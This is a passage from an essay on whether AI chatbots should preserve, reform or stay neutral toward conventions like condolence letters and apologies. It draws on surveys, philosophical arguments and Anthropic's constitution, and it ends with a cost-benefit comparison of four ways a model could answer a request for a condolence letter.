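Guilt and outrage can arise in at least three situations. People may be enforcing a norm that is as strong as ever. They may be defending a norm that many others have begun to ignore, which can make its defenders louder. Or they may dislike something only because it is new, as some people disliked typed letters. Complaints of that kind should fade even if no one changes their mind about what friends owe each other.

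Novelty doesn't adequately explain the guilt people feel about using AI for heartfelt messages. Hass's participants felt equally guilty about a friend's secret help, which is not new. They felt no guilt about printed cards, so they weren't simply attached to writing every word by hand. The existing norm against passing off other people's words as one's own seems to persist, although the confession box suggests it is under some strain. TechRadar's *1 in 8 Brits have used AI to write their Christmas cards* is another sign of strain, if those cards looked as though the sender had written them. The reaction to Google's advertisement is harder to classify, because parents have always helped children with letters and people had no settled view of how much help was too much.

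Familiarity with AI could still weaken these norms. In *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) asked 589 Americans to each rate the acceptability of 12 AI uses, from a list of 100, on a scale from 1 to 7. (This Eriksson is not the co-author of *Norms and Conventions*.) People with more experience of AI were more accepting. Participants' views on five qualities, including whether a use was dishonest or unnatural, predicted very accurately how acceptable they found it. The most acceptable item was thanking an AI assistant, so at least one everyday courtesy has spread to machines.

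But people who approve of AI may use it more, and national trends don't suggest that use leads to approval. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* puts personal use at 68% of Americans, up from 45% in late 2024. Gallup reports that Americans have become less positive about AI as they have grown more familiar with it. In polls by Quinnipiac University (2026), the share expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55% in less than a year. Respondents may have been thinking about jobs or schools, so the polls are weak evidence about condolences, but they are a reason not to assume that everyone will get used to AI as they got used to the typewriter.

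To find out what is happening to a norm, researchers have to ask the same question more than once. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised chatbots, compared people's views of chatbots before and after the study. After allowing for their initial views, people in the two personalised groups were slightly less likely than the control group to think it acceptable to seek advice from chatbots. Their views on seeking friendship from chatbots didn't differ from the control group's. The effects on views about advice were small, at about 0.2 standard deviations, and a single survey at the end could not have separated them from differences that existed at the start.

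Even small changes in wording can ruin such a comparison, but YouGov's 2023 question about emails to a colleague would be easy to repeat word for word. About 500 people answered it, since each respondent saw half of the uses. With two samples of that size, the 27% who said "never" would have to change by roughly this much before chance became an unlikely explanation:

1.96 × √(2 × 0.27 × 0.73 / 500) ≈ 0.055, or 5.5 percentage points

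YouGov's weighting makes its results slightly less precise, which raises the figure to about 6.4 points. A change of one point a year would take more than six years to show up in samples this small.

A better survey would describe one message, such as a condolence letter that AI drafted and the sender signed. It would ask respondents whether they had ever sent one, how many other people do, and whether it wrongs the reader. Eriksson and colleagues already ask about respondents' own conduct, other people's conduct and acceptability, but they don't ask people who have sent such a letter whether the reader would be entitled to complain. If senders increasingly said no while readers still said yes, the norm would be under strain. If both came to say no, they would no longer recognise the duty in that form, and researchers would have to ask what, if anything, they expected instead.

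## Should AI models conserve existing conventions?

How chatbots respond to requests for condolence letters will partly determine whether people still expect such letters to be the sender's own work. The companies that build chatbots largely decide those responses in advance. They could train a model to write the letter at once, to encourage the sender to write it, or to suggest that nobody needs such letters any more. Each choice could help a convention last or disappear, even if the company never thinks about etiquette.

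### Four policies

A developer has roughly four options:

- It can follow users' wishes, so that the model writes whatever letter a user asks for unless the letter would seriously harm someone.
- It can conserve current conventions by default, so that the model helps users do what the people around them already expect.
- It can reform conventions it thinks bad, by having the model steer users away from them.
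- It can try to stay neutral, so that the model neither defends a convention nor argues against it, and people keep or change their customs as they like.

Suppose the wives in a family write all the condolence letters, even to their husbands' relatives. Ruth's husband's uncle dies, and Ruth, who met the uncle twice, asks a chatbot whether she or her husband should write to the widow. A model that follows users' wishes tries to find out which answer would suit Ruth. A conserving model tells her that the widow probably expects the letter from her, and offers to help. A reforming model suggests that her husband write, since he knew his uncle. A neutral model describes how the family might take either choice, without recommending one.

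If Ruth just asks for a letter, the models differ less, and probably only the reforming model would bring up who should write it. Developers can also combine the policies, for example by having a model conserve most customs, reform a few and let users overrule it either way.

A model can hardly avoid influencing conventions, even if its developer intends it to be neutral, because it has to answer each request somehow. Suppose a million people a year ask one model for a condolence letter. If it replies with a finished letter, most of them will probably send something close to it. If it first asks what they remember about the dead person, perhaps one in ten will write something of their own. The choice between those two replies would then change 100,000 letters a year.

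*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point. The AI company Anthropic uses this document to set out how it wants its Claude models to behave and to train them. It says that because so many people send Claude messages, Claude's decisions about how to respond are "more like policies than individual ...". A secretary's habits, by contrast, affect only one employer's letters.

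Following users' wishes isn't neutral either. As the laboratory game about unpopular customs suggested, a chatbot that writes thank-you letters on request could keep the custom going after everyone has tired of it. It would also remove the thought that once went into the letters, which was the point of the duty.

Still, a developer can reduce its influence by making defaults easy to change, having the model ask users what they want before assuming anything, and varying the wording so that a million letters don't all contain the same phrase. This limited neutrality is worth having, but the developer still has to decide which default to start from.

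### What Anthropic's guidance covers

*Claude's Constitution* is mostly about judgment, safety, honesty and harm. Its guidance on helping users doesn't cover condolence letters, thank-you notes or apologies, but several passages are relevant to them.

The clearest departure from convention is Anthropic's deliberate choice to rule out white lies for its model, Claude. Many people think that someone who dislikes a present should say they love it. Askell and colleagues want Claude not to tell even that sort of lie, partly because it talks to so many people that a lie which seems kind in one conversation could damage trust in all the others. The blogger thezvi, in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, keeps a similar code but accepts that many good people tell white lies more freely.

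The rule also affects how Claude consoles people. Suppose someone's pet has died of a preventable illness, and they ask whether they could have done anything differently. Friends often answer that there was nothing anyone could have done. Askell and colleagues don't want Claude to say so if it isn't true. Claude can instead point out that hindsight makes things clearer than they were at the time, and that the person's grief shows how much they cared.

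These standards apply only to what Claude asserts on its own behalf. Whether it should help a user mislead someone else depends on how much harm the help would do. Claude could therefore presumably draft Nadia's note praising a vase she hates. It could also draft the old colleague's letter to the daughter, because the harm to her is uncertain and fairly small, and because Askell and colleagues treat harm that a user does with Claude's help as generally less serious than harm that Claude does directly. They also want Claude to avoid moralising at people who haven't asked for ethical guidance.

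Askell and colleagues want Claude to avoid encouraging people to rely on it in ways they wouldn't endorse on reflection, a test that comes close to the question of who should write a letter. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, and that is fine. The colleague might have felt the same about letters until he saw the daughter's face. But the test concerns what is good for the user, and the daughter is not the user. Claude should still consider her wellbeing, as it should for anyone a conversation affects, though the document gives no example of a reader who would have preferred the sender's own words.

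Askell and colleagues also want Claude to avoid damaging the social structures that help people reason and govern themselves. Their two examples of such damage are illegitimate concentrations of power and the loss of people's ability to think for themselves. They don't include the loss of customs of thanks and condolence, but if letters and apologies stop being evidence of what people feel, as Wojtowicz and DeDeo fear, it becomes harder for people to know what others think of them. Askell and colleagues worry that AI could make people's views more alike, and it could also make their expressions of sympathy more alike.

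Askell and colleagues want Claude to keep "a strong prior toward conventional, expected behavior" if it discovers a massive fraud in the middle of a task. They mean that it should raise concerns or stop work before doing anything drastic. The phrase is not about manners or a general policy of conserving customs, though a reader might take it that way.

### The case for conserving

People often don't know what a custom does for them until it is gone. Mussgnug (2025) bases an argument for caution on this in *Technology as uncharted territory*, though he writes about professions rather than etiquette. He thinks AI ethics too often treats AI as morally new and in need of new principles, when the clinics, schools and newsrooms that use it already have their own norms. Many of those norms reflect long experience and past failures.

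Psychiatrists, for example, rule out possible conditions one by one before settling on a diagnosis. Someone who gets a diagnosis from a chatbot skips that process. According to Mussgnug, such patients increasingly visit a professional only to confirm the diagnosis and get medication, and by then it is harder to diagnose them properly.

Mussgnug adapts his test from Helen Nissenbaum's work on privacy. People should be suspicious of a technology that breaks an established norm, but not condemn it automatically. Whoever wants to break the norm has to justify it, for instance by showing that the new practice serves the purposes of that setting better than the old one. He calls this a "measured and conditional" conservatism. A person who teaches on weekdays, sees friends in the evening and goes to church on Sunday has to follow different norms in each place, and Mussgnug thinks a general-purpose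 model that works in all of these settings should do the same. By this standard, a model that helps with a condolence letter shouldn't treat it like an office email.

The argument is stronger for psychiatry than for letters. Psychiatrists can compare a diagnosis with what later happens to the patient, and some rules of medical ethics exist because doctors once did terrible things without them. Nobody checks what thank-you letters achieve, but that also means a loss could go unnoticed. If Olberding is right that expressing thanks trains people to feel grateful, people who leave it to a chatbot might become slightly less grateful over twenty years, and they probably wouldn't realize why. However, we know just as little about the harms of a custom, such as how many people stayed silent after a death because they couldn't write a decent letter.

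Another argument draws on Valentini's account, on which people's commitment to a custom deserves some respect if it is authentic, permissible and not too burdensome to honour. Adding one question before a chatbot drafts a condolence letter would be a very small burden for its developer. The people who care most about these letters may be those who receive them, such as a bereaved daughter. They have no say in how the sender's chatbot responds, and their commitment gets no weight if it is designed to follow only the user's wishes.

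But the daughter and the colleague may belong to the same community and want different things. If half its members would gladly accept an AI draft, the community may have no shared commitment for an AI to respect. Even if it has one, the duty to respect it is weak on Valentini's theory, and could justify an AI in asking a question but not in refusing to write the letter.

The philosopher G. A. Cohen defended a different kind of conservatism, a bias towards keeping valuable things that already exist. He thought that someone who values a thing has a reason to keep it, even if they could replace it with something slightly better. Suppose AI-written condolences comforted the bereaved a little more, on average, than letters people write themselves. Cohen's view would still give us some reason to keep the older practice, just as a family might keep their grandmother's table when a shop sells a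 better one.

It is harder to say when a practice has become a different one. People kept writing to the bereaved after they began typing their letters, and most would say the custom survived. Cohen's bias also applies only to what is valuable, and he didn't extend it to injustice. It would therefore do little to protect the division of labour in Tom's family, however long that arrangement had lasted.

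The last argument is about who should decide whether conventions change. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at the AI company Google DeepMind, describe norms as "contingent social technologies", tools that communities make and remake to live together. They write mainly about whether AI systems could count as persons, which they think communities must decide collectively because there is no hidden fact about AI that would answer the question. If norms about letters are similar, a few companies should not rewrite them through the default settings of their products.

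Leibo and colleagues borrow much of their method from Elinor Ostrom, who studied how farmers shared irrigation systems. She found communities that managed such resources well by their own rules, although many experts thought this required private owners or state control. People who write and receive letters may likewise be able to work out their own rules about AI. This supports leaving change to them more than it supports conserving existing conventions. AI may also lead to new customs, for which there is no existing convention to conserve. Leibo and colleagues imagine a family that consults an AI version of its dead matriarch for decades, until her great-grandchildren feel they have a duty to look after it.

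They also treat moral language as a way of enforcing norms. They think calling something wrong presents a rule as exceptionally important and as applying to nearly everyone. So a chatbot that told millions of users it was wrong to delegate a condolence letter would be enforcing a norm more widely than any etiquette columnist has. A developer who wants to conserve existing conventions can reply that people already had this norm. But the developer would still have considerable power, because it would have to decide which norm people had.

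### The case against conserving

Some customs deserve to end. Mussgnug accepts that many norms rest on racism, sexism, classism or colonial history, and that AI may offer a good opportunity to reconsider them. A century ago, doctors made decisions with little input from their patients. In *The need for an empirical research program regarding human–AI relational norms*, Reinecke, Kappes and colleagues (2025) use this as an example of how far relationships can change. A medical chatbot designed to conserve the conventions of that time would have told patients to do as the doctor said. Reinecke and colleagues also warn that developers may build prejudices about gender or race into AI systems that play roles such as assistant or carer.

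Supporters of conserving can reply that their presumption is conditional and that they would drop customs like these. But then they need a way to tell which customs fail, and the developer again has to choose what to reform. Reforming a custom needn't always mean campaigning against it, though. A model could help Mina, the guest who couldn't bring herself to bless the dictator, find another way to show her hosts respect without telling everyone else in the country to stop blessing him.

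A second problem is that there may be no settled convention to conserve. Customs differ between countries and between friends, and many are already changing. In YouGov's poll about AI-written emails to colleagues, no answer got a majority. Asking who a letter is for and where the reader lives would help a model with differences between places, but it would help less with a custom that is changing, because two neighbours of the same age may expect different things.

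Freezing a custom could also prevent people from finding out whether they like the alternative. If typewriters had been unable to type condolences, nobody could have sent typed ones, and the people who minded them could never have gotten used to them. A default that users can easily turn off does much less damage than a refusal, though many people never change a default.

The user's right to choose also matters. Askell and colleagues want Claude to respect people's decisions about matters within their own lives, even when it disagrees. A model that lectures Ruth on who should write to the widow is interfering in her marriage. But a condolence letter isn't wholly within the sender's own life, because it is meant to do something for someone else. A user's choice to mislead a grieving daughter therefore deserves less respect than a choice of font.

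The strongest practical objection to conserving conventions concerns people who struggle with writing. Even critics of AI letters tend to make exceptions for people who have dyslexia or are writing in a second language. A developer that wants its model to conserve conventions could make the same exceptions, but its model usually has no way to identify who needs them. Asking users about their disabilities would be intrusive, while encouraging everyone equally to write their own letters would be hardest on the people the exceptions are meant to help.

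These objections are strong reasons for an AI model not to refuse requests or preach at users, but much weaker reasons to avoid a mild default of helping people keep a harmless custom unless they decline. A developer could adopt such a default without believing that today's customs are the best possible.

### Apologies and promises from chatbots

Models also affect conventions through what they say on their own behalf, and they often apologise. In *Chatbot apologies* (2025), Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz describe opening a conversation with Microsoft's Copilot by complaining that one of its earlier answers had cost them $130. Copilot said that it was really sorry and understood how frustrating this could be, though nothing in the conversation showed whether the complaint was true. When they asked Google's Gemini why it had assumed that a surgeon in a story was a man, it attributed this to "a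 subconscious bias on my part" and apologised.

Magnus and colleagues compare such messages with two kinds of human apology. A rote apology is something like the recording that regrets the delay while a caller waits on hold. A *categorical* apology, a term they take from the philosopher Nick Smith, is the weightiest kind. Smith lists twelve typical features of it. Among other things, the person apologising

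- acknowledges what happened and accepts the blame for it
- has the standing to accept that blame
- names the moral principle they broke
- commits to not doing it again
- feels appropriate emotions, such as guilt and sympathy.

Magnus and colleagues argue that a chatbot's apology is at most a rote one, though it often reads like a categorical apology because it names the mistake and mentions the user's feelings. An apology is between people who can recognise each other as responsible for what they do. A chatbot that apologises and later performs better hasn't had a change of heart, and it may apologise just as readily for a mistake it never made.

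They also consider whether users could usefully pretend that the apology was real. Pretending works for factual statements, since someone who treats a chatbot's output as testimony about train times may well catch the train. But a user who pretends that the chatbot is sorry learns nothing about the world outside it. Users could learn something from its apologies if it apologised more for serious errors and not at all when it had been right.

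Promises raise a similar problem. Löhr, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, imagines a home assistant that gets the time of a film wrong and promises to be more careful in future. Löhr thinks the user can't properly hold the assistant to its promise, or blame the manufacturer, because the device has to learn by making mistakes. So either the assistant didn't really promise anything, or people need a broader idea of responsibility, which is the option Löhr prefers.

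That excuses the manufacturer rather easily, since it could have designed the assistant not to make promises. Broadening the idea might also weaken it. Hume thought promises relied on the threat of losing other people's trust, which harms a person but, as far as anyone knows, not a home assistant. If people got used to promises made without that threat, they might take each other's promises less seriously.

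Magnus and colleagues worry mainly that chatbots will mislead their users, not that human apologies will lose meaning. But phrases can lose meaning through overuse, as "Yours sincerely" did. Someone who has read "I understand how frustrating this must be" from software every day for a year may find it scripted when a friend says it. Detailed apologies, like Nadia's to Tom about his son, could lose more, because chatbots now offer that kind of detail to anyone who complains.

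On the other hand, recorded messages have apologised to callers for decades, and people can still tell a recording from a friend. They judge an apology by who makes it and what that person does next, and a chatbot can't imitate either for Nadia. If familiar phrases lose their force, she can use other words or apologise to Tom in person. That would change only the form of the apology, and probably not by much. Thanks seem even safer, since shops and websites have thanked customers automatically for years without making people doubt their friends' gratitude.

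Chatbots might do more harm by changing what people expect of each other. Reinecke and colleagues wonder whether people who are used to AI companions will come to want "one-way" relationships with humans, in which only one side has needs. Someone who always gets an instant apology from a chatbot may also lose patience with a friend who takes three days to apologize and wants to discuss who was at fault. There is no evidence on this yet. Reinecke and colleagues propose asking representative samples what people and AI systems in the same role owe others, and repeating the questions over the years. For instance, a survey could ask how important it is for a human teacher or an AI teacher to encourage a student. An earlier study that used this method found that Americans expected siblings to care for each other without tracking who owed what, and that such expectations predicted which acts people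 judged to be wrong.

Developers can cut down on automatic apologies before the results are in. "That was wrong, and the film starts at nine" gives the user all the useful information. However, Magnus and colleagues cite research suggesting that users prefer apologies with explanations and empathy, so removing apologies might make a company's product less popular.

### One request, four replies

The old colleague types in the father's name, the illness and a line about their years in the same office, and adds, "Write my condolence letter." A model could respond in four main ways.

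The model could write the letter. The colleague gets what he asked for, and the daughter hears from someone who might otherwise have put off writing until it was too late. But he can send it without giving her father another thought. The model also has very little information, so if it writes "I will always remember his kindness", it is inventing a memory for the colleague to sign as his own. A developer could prevent this under any of the four policies by having the model use only what the sender has supplied and leave a gap for anything else.

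The model could first ask the colleague, "What do you remember about him? One small thing is enough." If he recalls that her father kept a spare umbrella in his desk for anyone caught in the rain, the letter will contain something true that only a colleague would know. He will also have spent a minute thinking about the man, which he avoided in the original story. This detail could also mislead her about who wrote the rest of the letter, as Jackie Kennedy's postscripts misled her aunts.

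The model could coach him by asking him to write three sentences himself, then telling him which one sounds stiff and suggesting that he mention the umbrella earlier. The daughter would then be right to assume that he wrote the letter, and he would get some practice for the next one. But this takes him half an hour, and someone with dyslexia or someone writing in a second language may find it humiliating and give up.

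Finally, it could decline and explain that a condolence letter should come from him. This defends the custom most openly but probably does the least good, because he can get the letter from another chatbot in a minute, and a less determined person may send nothing. Declining also assumes an answer to the dispute about delegated words.

| Reply | What it preserves | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Write it | The sender's choice, and a letter for the daughter | Often, any thought about her father |
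| Ask for memories first | Some attention, and details that are true | A little time, and perhaps a more convincing false impression |
| Coach | The sender's own words and practice in finding them | Much more time, especially for people who struggle |
| Decline | The rule that people write their own letters | The letter itself, for anyone who gives up |

Askell and colleagues suggest imagining 1,000 different people who all send the same message, then choosing the reply that would be best for the whole group. This helps with the choice between writing the letter at once and asking for memories first. Let

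- *a* be the share of people who think about the dead person only because the model asks
- *d* be the share who give up when it asks, and send nothing
- *v* be how much better a thoughtful letter is than a thoughtless one
- *s* be how much better a thoughtless letter is than silence.

Asking first does more good if

*a* × *v* > *d* × *s*

Suppose 300 of the 1,000 answer thoughtfully when they otherwise wouldn't have thought about the dead person, and 50 give up. Asking is then better if *s* is less than six times *v*. If 100 answer thoughtfully and 100 give up, asking is better only if *s* is less than *v*. A developer could estimate *a* and *d* by asking the question of some users and not others. It couldn't learn *v* or *s* that way, because only bereaved people know what the letters meant to them.

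The developer can also reduce *d* by having the model ask once and offer to write the letter without an answer, so that hardly anyone has a reason to give up. Some people who would have answered will skip the question, so *a* falls too, but probably by less than *d*. That makes a single optional question a better default than any of the four replies in its pure form. A user who wants coaching can still ask for it, and the model can leave the question out when the letter is for a customer or a distant acquaintance, who would expect only a few formal lines.

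This default mostly follows the user's wishes and keeps a little of the custom. It leaves open whether the colleague should tell the daughter about the AI. The model's only information about her is what he types, but it could ask whether he knows how she would feel about an AI draft. If she had once told him she would rather have two clumsy lines of his own, her wishes would be a better guide than any general convention.
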